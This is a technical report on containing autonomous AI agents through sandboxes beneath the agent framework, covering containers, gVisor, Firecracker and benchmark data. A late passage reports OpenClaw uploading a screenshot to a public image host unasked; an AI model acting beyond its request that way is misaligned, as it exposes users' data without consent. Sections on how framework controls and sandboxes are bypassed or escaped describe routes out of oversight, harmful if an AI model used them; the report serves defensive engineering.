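# Containment standards for autonomous software agents that do not depend on the agent framework

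## Agent frameworks and the layers beneath them

An autonomous software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. It runs commands, edits files and calls other services over a network, often on the same laptop that holds its user's email and passwords. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. It usually relies on a sandbox, a restricted environment for running the agent or only the code it produces.

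The agent framework, the software that runs the model in a loop, offers it tools and passes results back, now enforces many of the limits on what an agent can do. Operating systems and virtual machines confined untrusted programs long before agents existed, and they do so regardless of which framework or model started the program. A containment standard could therefore apply to these lower layers, where one boundary could contain any agent.

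Many engineers call the framework a harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness and reserves "framework" for the libraries developers use to build agents, though it adds that the distinction is disappearing. In the broad sense, "agent framework" covers both harnesses and these libraries.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to convert the price list in prices.csv to euros at today's rate. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would then follow. Other frameworks follow much the same sequence.

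The framework assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Suppose the model calls a file-writing tool and supplies a short Python script, convert.py, which opens prices.csv and fetches the exchange rate from a web address. The framework saves the script, adds the result to the prompt and sends it to the model again. The model then proposes the command "python3 convert.py" for the shell tool, which can start any program the user could start by typing a command.

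The framework can then compare the proposal with its rules and, if the rules require it, ask the user. Then it starts the script. When the script finishes, the framework appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The model produces only text, and the framework turns that text into action. This makes the framework a natural place for controls, and the best place for some of them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists caps on the number of steps, on spending and on how deeply agents may start further agents. But the framework handles convert.py only before it starts and after it ends, and while the script is running it is an ordinary program.

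### From the framework down to the hardware

A running script is a process, a program with its own memory and, by default, the privileges of whoever started it. To use the disk or the network card, it has to go through the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and processes. Each request to the kernel is a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* page describes as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel".

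When convert.py opens prices.csv, Python makes a system call that includes the file's path, and the kernel checks whether the user running the script may read the file. To get the exchange rate, the script looks up the numeric address for the website's domain name, then makes more system calls to connect to that address. The kernel receives the address but usually not the domain name.

The kernel may run on a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines and isolates them from each other with the processor's help. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles the script's system calls. The hypervisor handles that kernel's requests to the virtual hardware, mostly traffic to a virtual disk and a virtual network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, built to start fast. The processor, the lowest layer, keeps each process out of memory that belongs to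 the kernel or to other processes.

| Layer | What it handles when convert.py runs | Opening the file | Contacting the web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The command that starts the script, and the script's text if its own tool saved it | Can refuse the whole script, or search its text for clues | The same |
| Process | Function calls inside the Python interpreter | Ordinary Python sets no limit; a restricted runtime such as WebAssembly can | The same |
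| Kernel | System calls with a path or a numeric address | Can refuse this one path | Can refuse this address, or all connections |
| Hypervisor | Virtual disk and network traffic | Can leave the file out of the virtual machine | Can drop the traffic, or supply no network card |
| Hardware | Instructions and memory accesses | Cannot tell one file from another | Cannot tell one address from another |

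The enforcement point is the component that allows or refuses an action. For this script, the kernel is the most obvious candidate, because the script can reach the file and the address only through separate requests to the kernel. Egress control, the set of rules on which outside addresses and services a sandbox may contact, often sits in a proxy as well. A proxy is a relay that all traffic must pass through, and it can work with domain names, while the kernel has only numeric addresses.

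A hypervisor's restrictions are coarser, but they still hold if the script takes over the kernel above. That is the reason for adding a second isolation boundary, meaning a mechanism that separates code in the sandbox from the machine beneath it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the problem differently in its toolkit for testing capable models, rating isolation separately for tooling (which tools the model gets), host (whether the model can break out to the machine) and network. Of the three, only tooling depends mainly on the agent framework.

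The layers also differ in the size of their trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must function correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the kernel blocks access to a path, the base contains the kernel, the processor, and whatever sets the kernel's rules. If the framework blocks it, the base also includes the framework and every tool that could act on the framework's behalf.

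### Why limits inside the framework are weak

The first problem is that coding agents usually have their user's access by default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a coding harness as a process that opens shells, changes files and makes network connections under its operator's identity. Half a century ago, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle that a program should run with the least privilege its job requires, so that "the default situation is lack of access". In the price list example, the user can read both prices.csv and the login keys in the next folder, so convert.py can too. A framework that has approved "python3 convert.py" doesn't control which of those files the script opens.

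*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, across 13 frameworks. Failures in the framework contributed to 218 of them. In 77 reports, the framework had rules for its own file tools, but the rules did not apply to programs that the agent started through the shell. In 52, a filter judged the wording of a command when the harm lay in its effect. The paper gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The reports are complaints and vulnerability notices, so they cannot yield a failure rate, and an AI agent did the first labelling of most of them, with the researchers reviewing its output. The collection is still the best available catalogue of how framework controls fail.

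Several frameworks do hand enforcement to the operating system, which deals with the script problem, but they still decide when to do so. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from add-on servers must enforce their own limits. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, according to the company's post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Of the six frameworks that Zhong and colleagues compared, OpenCode had no sandbox and three left it to the user to switch on. Codex and Cursor enabled theirs by default, but if a command failed, they could ask the user to rerun it without the sandbox.

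Coding agents also differ in the isolation they provide. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven in their July 2026 versions. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's agent, had sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows. Claude Code had one that users could turn on. Hermes left isolation to whichever of six backends the user picked and provided none for local use. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw had no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers document their reasons and leave sandboxing to extensions. Size does not explain the differences, since Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines of code.

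The rules above the sandbox vary just as much. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules for shell commands in Claude Code, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. For a file outside the project folder, Gemini CLI's own tools refused access, Claude Code's asked for permission and Cursor's went ahead without asking. Some apparent rules have no mechanism to enforce them. OpenCode tells the model that edits will fail on files it has not read, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. A company that wants one policy for all its agents must therefore write it several times and revise it as the products change. Codex, for instance, changed its main Linux mechanism in the middle of 2026. OpenHands, another of the eleven, can now run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable backends, so even choosing a single product no longer determines which limits apply.

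When no rule covers an action, agent frameworks ask the user for permission. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure is ambiguous on its own, because most of the requests may well have deserved approval. But Anthropic's engineers also observed that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. They then added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder but blocks the network by default. The agent seldom has to ask permission within those limits, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

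Programmers describe the same habit in themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People seldom overstate their own carelessness, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher. The prompts also give careful readers little information. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of the field. For the price list, that line would be "python3 convert.py", which shows neither the file nor the web address.

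### The case for the framework

The one serious argument against all this is that only the framework has the user's request. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) makes this point about containers and virtual machines, which restrict an environment but do not assess whether an action suits the task. If prices.csv is in the same folder as the user's tax return, the kernel permits the agent to read both, and only someone who has seen the request can tell that the tax return has nothing to do with exchange rates. Users seem to reason this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task.

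Aravind describes a layer that intercepts each tool call and allows it, denies it or asks the user. In a very small trial, it made the expected decision on 13 of 14 calls. It was overcautious on the other, because a text rule against deleting everything on the disk also matched a deletion in a temporary folder. Aravind states that the tool provides no kernel-level isolation.

The argument shows that the lower layers are not enough. It is weaker support for putting enforcement in the framework, because knowing the task helps little with a script whose actions the framework never handles. Decisions can also be made in one place and enforced in another. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that runs in the kernel, stops the agent at a sensitive path and immediately prompts the user for a decision, naming the file. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and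 interrupted the user less.

### Specifications, tests, certificates and purchasing rules

"Standard" can mean several things, including a specification or a conformance test. A specification states requirements, such as that a sandbox must refuse every connection to an address the operator has not listed. A conformance test is a repeatable check of whether a product meets the specification, such as running convert.py with an unlisted address to see whether the connection fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bulletin *What is this thing called Conformance?* stresses that such tests work by falsification. One failure proves that a product does not conform, but passing every test only raises confidence that it does.

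Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product or organization meets a standard. NIST makes certification depend on testing with an official test suite in a prescribed way, but developers can also use a test suite without seeking a certificate. Buyers are obliged to choose a certified product only if a procurement rule requires it. Such a rule is a condition that a buyer sets, such as a ministry's refusal to purchase agents that run outside a certified sandbox. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that US agencies already use testing and certification to gain confidence that suppliers meet such conditions. Agencies may rely on private programs where suitable ones exist.

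Whether a script can connect to an unlisted address is easy to test because the connection either opens or fails, whichever framework launched the script. It is much harder to test whether an agent read only what its task required, because the right answer changes with every request. How much of the containment between these two cases could be standardized beneath the framework is an open question.

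## Containers and gVisor

A Linux container is an ordinary process, or a group of them, restricted by several separate kernel mechanisms that each limit something different. gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, runs the same packaged software but puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between that software and the machine's own kernel. Containers and gVisor differ mainly in how much an operator has to trust the machine's own kernel.

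### How to build a container

Suppose an operator runs convert.py, the price list script, in a container. The container's first mechanism is the namespace, which gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree, the list of running processes or the network connections. If the operator builds the script's file tree from the folder with prices.csv and leaves out the folder with the login keys, the script has no path to the keys. A new network namespace has no link to the outside until someone adds one.

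A control group, or cgroup, limits how much memory and processor time a set of processes can use, and how many processes the set can contain. A script that keeps starting copies of itself reaches the process limit before it exhausts the machine. Linux also splits the powers of root, the administrator account, into a few dozen capabilities, including one for reconfiguring the network. A container can drop all of them, so that even a process running as root inside it lacks those powers.

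The kernel runs a seccomp filter at the start of each system call, and the filter allows or refuses the call based on its type and numeric arguments. The filter cannot read the program's memory, where the file path is stored, so it can block opening files altogether but cannot allow prices.csv while blocking a tax return. Linux has more than 300 system calls. Docker blocks about 44 of them by default, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

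Kernel modules such as SELinux and AppArmor can treat the two files differently by enforcing mandatory access rules. An administrator writes these rules, and they apply even when a file's own permissions would allow access.

Anthropic's guide combines most of these mechanisms in one example command for running an agent. The command drops every capability, loads a custom seccomp filter, disconnects the network, and caps the container at 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. It also makes the filesystem read-only except for two temporary folders in memory. The price list agent could not finish its job under those settings because it has to fetch an exchange rate and save a new file. Its operator would have to add a writable folder and controlled outbound network access. A standard can require certain mechanisms, but some of their settings will always depend on the task.

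Docker leaves the last step, starting the process, to a smaller program called a container runtime, usually runc. runc takes a folder that holds the container's files and a configuration file, config.json. This file lists the program to start, the user it runs as, the folders to mount, the namespaces, the cgroup limits, the capabilities to keep, the seccomp filter and any SELinux or AppArmor settings. runc creates a process in the new namespaces, applies the limits, switches the process to its new file tree, drops the capabilities, loads the filter and starts the script in that process. After that, runc is not involved in the script's system calls. The format of config.json is a shared specification, so operators can replace runc with another runtime. According to gVisor's documentation, its runtime, runsc, takes the same kind of folder as input.

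If config.json leaves out a restriction, runc does not add it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five sandbox products on one server with their default settings. Daytona, the only one built on runc, had no seccomp filter on any of the container's threads. Daytona would still meet a purchasing rule that required only "a container."

### Sandboxes for single commands

Coding agents on laptops often run in lighter sandboxes than containers. bubblewrap, a small Linux launcher, creates namespaces for one command and mounts only the folders that command needs. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process without administrator rights give up access to files and network ports, for itself and every program it starts. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of rules to a process. Anthropic's sandbox runtime uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and needs no container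 image.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox of this kind for agents. Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that the operator can set in advance. For example, Landlock restricts which folders convert.py can read, and seccomp blocks system calls that the script should never make. Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the script is running, such as the address it is about to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against a list and makes the connection itself, so the script cannot change the address after the check.

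Wang and Zheng list typical start-up times of about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and a similar tool, 100 for Firecracker microVMs, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker without administrator rights. They benchmarked only Sandlock, ordinary Docker and an unconfined process. They describe no test behind the other figures, so those are best treated as rough estimates.

The Sandlock measurements come from one six-core workstation running Linux 6.18. Over 20 runs of a trivial command, Sandlock added a median of about 5 ms, and Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second. In five runs of Redis, an in-memory database, with 100,000 requests each, Sandlock matched the unconfined speed to within the noise, and Docker reached about 76% of it. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but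 a call to a model takes thousands of times longer than that.

An agent that starts a new Docker container for each of 30 commands a minute would spend about eight seconds of each minute waiting for containers. Sandlock would cut that wait to 0.2 seconds. An operator can also avoid most of the wait in Docker by running all the commands in one open container, but the commands can then interfere with each other's files.

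Sandlock passed all ten of Wang and Zheng's checks on what it should allow or deny. The checks tested whether it functions correctly and did not include attempts to break the sandbox. The agent framework that embeds Sandlock must also be trusted, because it chooses the policy for each command. The kernel enforces Sandlock's rules on any script, but a company that wanted one policy across several frameworks would still have to control the policy each framework requests.

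### One kernel for everyone

Containers and process sandboxes share a weakness because the contained program makes its system calls to the same host kernel that enforces every restriction on it. A program that exploits a serious flaw in the code behind a permitted call may take over the kernel, including the namespaces, filters and other restrictions it enforces. The gVisor project's introduction for security researchers describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the host's exact kernel version in Daytona's container, so the sandbox depended on the host's kernel patches.

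Kernels and container runtimes have both had vulnerabilities that let contained code escape. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) lists seven from 2022 to 2024, some in Linux and some in the container software around it. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing form of isolation, but the vulnerabilities are publicly documented.

A strict seccomp filter reduces exposure by leaving fewer system calls to attack. This suits a web server that does the same few things all day. An agent may compile a program, start a browser and set up a database within an hour, and a filter broad enough for all of that has to permit most system calls. gVisor's introduction points out that any general-purpose filter has this problem. It is especially hard to avoid in a standard that has to work for every agent.

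### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor gives the contained program a different kernel to call. The main component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that does the work of a Linux kernel. It has its own system calls, memory management, file systems and network stack, all rewritten from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. gVisor's documentation specifies one Sentry for each sandbox and, for each container inside it, one Gofer, a separate process that provides access to files.

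When a script requests its own process ID, the Sentry looks it up in a table and returns it without requesting it from the host kernel. If a program has to wait for data from another program, the Sentry may make its own call to the host kernel to pause the waiting program. The Sentry never forwards a program's call to the host, so a program cannot use a Linux feature that the Sentry does not implement.

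To do this, gVisor must intercept each system call before the host kernel acts on it. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes two supported methods. Systrap, the default since mid-2023, uses a seccomp filter that makes the kernel send a signal to the calling thread instead of refusing the call. The signal passes control to gVisor. The other method uses KVM, the virtualization built into Linux, and runs the Sentry as though it were the kernel of a virtual machine. KVM is faster when gVisor runs directly on a physical machine, and Systrap is usually faster inside a virtual machine. Many rented cloud servers are virtual machines that don't support virtualization themselves, so gVisor needs Systrap to run on them. gVisor no longer supports an older method that used ptrace, the Linux interface for debuggers.

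The Sentry runs under restrictions too, with its own namespaces, very few capabilities and a seccomp filter. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, calls this filter the project's second layer of defense. The filter slows gVisor somewhat because the host kernel has to run it on every system call the Sentry makes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter permitted 84 different system calls. The Sentry used 33 of them when the sandbox repeatedly printed a line of text and 41 when it loaded two Python data libraries. Under runc, the same two tests used 57 and 62 different calls, and no filter would have stopped a hostile program from making others.

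These counts are a crude measure, since one complicated call can expose more kernel code than a dozen simple ones. They also change with the settings. gVisor (2020) warned that using the host's network stack instead of the Sentry's own adds 15 calls to the permitted list. Even so, one list can serve every agent because the filter restricts the Sentry rather than the agent's programs, an arrangement that ordinary containers lack.

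### What happens when the script opens prices.csv

Under runc, Python opens prices.csv by passing the script's path directly to the host kernel in an openat system call. The kernel runs the container's seccomp filter, which allows the call because almost every program needs it. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks that the script's user has permission to read the file, applies any SELinux or AppArmor rules and opens the file. It returns a file descriptor, a number that Python uses for later reads.

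Under gVisor with Systrap, Python makes the same call, but the host kernel stops it at the filter and the Sentry handles it instead. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file tree. If the file is in a project folder that the operator has mounted from the host, the Sentry makes its own openat call, relative to a descriptor for that folder that the Gofer provided when the sandbox started. The host kernel checks this call against the Sentry's filter, which allows it only if the call forbids following symbolic links, entries that point to files elsewhere. The host then opens prices.csv and returns a descriptor to the Sentry, which gives Python a number from its own table. The host still opens the file, but the script does not directly set the arguments of the host's call.

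gVisor handles files that the script creates elsewhere in the container in fewer steps. By default, it lays an in-memory file system over the container's own files, and the Sentry can create new files there without opening anything on the host (Ranjan, 2023, *Rootfs Overlay*).

Before June 2023, the Gofer opened host files by default and the Sentry's filter blocked the Sentry from opening them itself, so every file operation required an exchange between the two processes. In *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, Ranjan (2023) reports that letting the Sentry open files made a simple file query more than twice as fast and cut the running time of more realistic workloads by 12%. But the change also gave the Sentry the same file privileges as the Gofer, and made gVisor rely less on the filter and more on the host kernel's separation of file trees. According to gVisor's documentation, a setting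 turns the new mode off. Two machines running the same version of gVisor can therefore have different boundaries, and a certificate that named only the product and version would not show which boundary a machine had.

Even with the stricter setting, gVisor depends on the host in some ways. Its *Security Model* states that gVisor generally does not protect against hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from, for example, the timing of a shared processor. Sandboxes also share the host kernel. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and started another beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. Contention for the host kernel's internal locks slowed the first program under both runc and gVisor. In a Firecracker microVM, its speed did not depend on the other programs.

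The Sentry, gVisor's kernel, has its own bugs, and the project's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks escapes to the host as the most severe kind. According to gVisor's introduction, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which have no code in common. That is a good reason to expect fewer escapes than from plain containers, but it is not enough to estimate how many fewer.

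### Speed and compatibility

gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates the costs that follow from the design, such as intercepting every system call, from those that better code could remove. Its own benchmarks use ptrace and a version of Linux from 2017, so they are no longer a guide to current speeds. Moore and Zenla published newer ones in January 2025. They ran Docker with runc and gVisor with Systrap on the same eight-core physical server and averaged five runs of each test. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports overheads from a deployment of healthcare agents on gVisor.

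| Work | Docker with runc | gVisor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a container | 572 ms | 684 ms | Moore and Zenla |
| Finding prime numbers, rounds per second | 368 | 367 | Moore and Zenla |
| Web server test with 10,000 requests | 15 ms | 220 ms | Moore and Zenla |
| Opening a network connection | Baseline | 2 to 5 ms longer | *Caging the Agents* |
| Reading a file from start to end | Baseline | 20 to 40% overhead | *Caging the Agents* |

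The prime number test ran equally fast because gVisor does not intercept ordinary computation. The web server, which did little except make system calls, ran almost fifteen times slower. Anthropic's guide shows the same pattern, with no overhead on computation, simple system calls about half as fast, and programs that constantly open and close files running up to 10 to 200 times slower. The guide does not give a date or test design for these figures.

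gVisor usually adds little overhead to real applications. The Chinese financial technology company Ant reported that, after considerable tuning, 70% of its applications on gVisor had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3% (gVisor, 2021). An agent also spends much of its time waiting for its model. In the healthcare deployment, each model call took 500 to 3,000 ms, so a few extra milliseconds per connection made no practical difference. For coding agents, large software builds are the likely exception. When Moore and Zenla timed a Linux kernel build, Edera's product was 5% slower than Docker but 59% faster than gVisor.

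Start-up time depends less on the isolation than on the software that manages the containers. In January 2025, gVisor added 112 ms to the 572 ms that Docker took without it, and the *Performance Guide* attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker. *NitroBox*, a 2026 paper on sandboxes for training agents, attributes much of the delay to the central process that manages containers. Users may notice the start-up delay even with plain containers. *AgentBound* (2025) put the servers that supply agents with tools into containers and measured an extra 150 to 300 ms on macOS and up to 400 ms on Debian Linux, all of it at start-up.

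gVisor can also save a running sandbox and restore it later, which spares an agent from setting up the same environment again. In tests that gVisor's developers published on 12 November 2026, restoring a 2 GiB sandbox took 939 ms from a slow disk and 71 ms when the host already had the data in memory.

Compatibility used to be the stronger objection, because the Sentry has to reproduce decades of Linux behavior. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) ran the largest compatibility test in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, using 74,379 cases from ten collections of programming tasks. The pass rate was 86.78% under runc and 85.18% under gVisor. They then traced the differences, with AI agents doing much of the diagnosis, and contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, which raised its pass rate to 86.91%.

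Some failures came from missing features, such as a system call for copying part of a file. In another case, gVisor overwrote a value that Linux leaves unchanged, and a common terminal program kept a processor core 97% busy while idle. Other failures were indirectly due to gVisor. A build tool sometimes tried to delete a folder while another part of the build was still writing to it, and gVisor's slower system calls made this collision more likely.

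The final figures probably overstate gVisor's compatibility slightly. Tan and colleagues measured the improvement on the same tasks that had revealed the bugs, so unfamiliar software should fail somewhat more often. The averages also combine test collections where gVisor did worse than runc with others where it did better. In one, gVisor passed 1.5 percentage points more cases, which more likely reflects unreliable tests than any advantage over real Linux. Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, more closely resembles agents' everyday work. All 89 passed under runc, while 84 passed under gVisor before the fixes and 87 after them. Two failures in 89 would inconvenience some users but don't rule out gVisor as a common boundary. The gap may have narrowed further since, because in September 2026 gVisor's developers added support for full desktop applications and for systemd, the program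 that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

### Three agents on gVisor

In April 2026, gVisor developers Perot and Chen ran three agent frameworks (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent) in separate gVisor sandboxes on one cloud machine, as they describe in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (2026). Each agent used a different model, and all three were connected to a chat room whose server also ran in a sandbox. They used the official container images, adding packages such as a web browser to two of them. They selected gVisor with one option in the command that started each container and did not have to change the agents' code.

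This is direct evidence that one boundary can serve several frameworks, and it is more convincing because the three were not designed to work together. However, it is a demonstration by the product's developers. Perot and Chen call the arrangement "contrived" and warn readers not to copy its settings, which turned off login checks. They did not attack the sandboxes or measure how often the agents completed their tasks.

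One group of containers had to use fixed IP addresses because Docker's usual name lookup did not work with gVisor's network stack. Hermes runs its commands in Docker containers, so Perot and Chen ran a second copy of Docker inside a gVisor sandbox, with looser settings than usual. All of Hermes's commands shared that sandbox. Perot and Chen would have preferred a separate sandbox for each tool call, but gVisor is still hard to integrate into existing applications.

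OpenClaw also uploaded a screenshot it had taken of a website to a public image-hosting service without being asked. Its chat window could not display the image, so it replied with a link. The image was harmless, and gVisor worked as intended, since Perot and Chen had given the sandbox open internet access.

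## Firecracker microVMs and WebAssembly

gVisor reproduces Linux in an ordinary program. A microVM gives each sandbox a real Linux kernel and relies on the processor to confine it. WebAssembly takes the opposite approach and leaves the program no kernel to call, only the functions that an operator supplies. Almost any Linux software runs in a microVM, and almost none of it runs in WebAssembly without changes.

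### Hardware virtualization

A kernel normally controls the whole machine. Modern processors have a guest mode, in which a kernel can still switch between programs and manage their memory, but certain operations cause a VM exit, which stops the kernel and returns control to the hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host's kernel.

The processor also translates memory addresses twice. The guest kernel keeps tables that convert a program's addresses into what would be physical addresses on a real machine. The processor then converts those addresses with a second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change. If the hypervisor gives a virtual machine 256 MB, the second set covers only those 256 MB, so even an attacker who fully controls the guest kernel cannot address another sandbox's memory.

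When a script makes a system call, the guest kernel handles it, often without involving the host. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) point out in *Firecracker* that this avoids the trade-off between features and protection that seccomp filters impose on containers. A guest kernel can offer every Linux feature because the host doesn't depend on it for protection.

The host is still exposed through the virtual devices. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), sets up the virtual machine and imitates its disk, network card and other hardware. QEMU, the usual choice in 2020, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and imitated over 40 devices, including USB, video and sound. A mistake in the code for any device could put the host at risk, and an agent that edits files and runs tests needs very few of them.

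### Firecracker's devices and jailer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs, and released it as open source in late 2018. Lambda had previously put each customer's programs in containers inside a virtual machine reserved for that customer. AWS wanted to pack thousands of programs from different customers onto one server without asking customers to change their code.

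Firecracker keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller virtual machine monitor (VMM). The 2020 version provided virtual disks, network cards, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller written in fewer than 50 lines of code. It could not boot Windows or move a running virtual machine to another server.

Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared folders for security reasons. To share a folder, the host has to process file names, links and permissions on the guest's behalf. With a virtual disk, the host only reads and writes numbered blocks, and the guest kernel organizes them into files.

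Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. To read from the disk, the guest kernel places a request in shared memory and notifies the host, which causes a VM exit. The Firecracker process checks the request, reads the blocks from a disk image and copies the data into the guest's memory. Firecracker must therefore handle malformed or hostile requests safely. AWS wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

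A companion program, the jailer, confines the Firecracker process before the guest boots. It gives the process its own file tree and namespaces, drops its privileges and applies a seccomp filter. In 2020, the filter allowed 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 device-control commands. As with gVisor, the filter can be strict because it only has to work for one fixed program. An attacker who took over the guest kernel and then Firecracker would still be in a tightly restricted process.

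AWS has reported flaws in both Firecracker and its jailer this year. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in the jailer that could allow files on the host to be overwritten. A later AWS bulletin (2026) covers a flaw in PCI transport, an optional method of connecting virtual devices. AWS fixed that flaw, and machines with the default setting were never exposed. An auditor would therefore need to know the Firecracker version, the device settings, and whether the operator used the jailer.

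### Boot time, memory and code size

Firecracker's best-known figures date from 2020, and the software has gained features since. *Firecracker v1.14.0* introduced a persistent-memory device and a way to add memory to a running machine. *Firecracker v1.16.0* included preview support for adding and removing disks and network cards on a running machine.

*WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) reports newer start-up times, based on starting each of three small programs 1,000 times on an eight-core machine with a laptop-class processor. The guests were unikernels, which combine one program with only the operating system code it needs.

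| | In 2020 | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Under 125 ms | 94 ms from scratch, or 30 ms with the virtual machine already configured (Fiasco and colleagues) |
| Memory overhead | Under 5 MB by design, about 3 MB measured | Under 5 MiB, in Anthropic's current guide, which describes no new test |
| Code | About 50,000 lines of Rust | Probably more, given the added devices |
| Devices | Disk, network, serial port, partial keyboard controller | Also persistent memory, expandable memory and optional PCI |

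A unikernel has less to do at boot than Linux, so the start-up times are not evidence that Firecracker has become faster. The 2020 tests also ran Linux without most of its drivers and without a network card. A network card added about 20 ms, and the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 ms, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker does not emulate. An operator who boots an unmodified kernel can expect start-up to take about a second.

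Even 125 ms was too slow for Lambda when a customer was waiting, so AWS kept a few microVMs booted in advance. If a server needs eight new microVMs a second and each takes 125 ms, one spare is enough on average. Operators can also save a booted machine as a snapshot and restore copies of it. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nanvix* that each copy must reset its source of random numbers, or two sandboxes could generate the same secret keys. Operators can't safely share a snapshot between customers if it contains any customer's code.

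The memory figure covers only the Firecracker process. The guest kernel, the Python interpreter and the agent's own programs need far more, which can limit how many agents fit on a server. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that adjusts how many agents stay in memory and run at once. Its developers moved it from Docker to Firecracker and tested it with 8, 12 and 16 GB of host memory. A baseline without those adjustments ran out of memory and succeeded in only 20 to 70% of attempts. The design worked with both Docker and Firecracker, so this kind of adjustment can be independent of the isolation method.

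Disk access was Firecracker's main weakness in 2020. A microVM managed about 13,000 small reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because Firecracker handled requests one at a time. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this, and the figure is too old to base a choice on today. But a large software build reads thousands of small files, so an operator should measure disk speed during such a build, as well as measuring start-up time.

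### Kata Containers and SideKernel

Firecracker replaces QEMU rather than Docker, so an operator still needs other software to fetch images and manage sandboxes. Kata Containers, an open-source project from 2017, meets that need by running ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines. An operator can keep the same container images and much of the same management software, while each container or group of related containers gets its own kernel.

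*Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), a paper on confidential containers, measured start times of 6.7 seconds for Kata, 1.0 for runc and 0.4 for Docker. Docker normally uses runc, so it should not have been faster than runc alone. The setups probably differed in more than their isolation, and Kata's delay in that test is weak evidence of its delay on other machines.

Firecracker needs KVM and therefore Linux, but many developers run agents on Macs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for Macs. Its VMM uses Apple's virtualization framework and boots a small Linux kernel from the Kata project, with Ubuntu's files on top. A small program inside the guest mounts the user's current folder and makes the guest's network services available on the Mac. The agent's login key stays on the Mac, where a proxy adds it to outgoing requests.

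Prasakis designed SideKernel around a survey of 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox and 35 had never used one, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common among developers in general. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight had trouble setting up their tools again, and seven found file sharing hard or slow.

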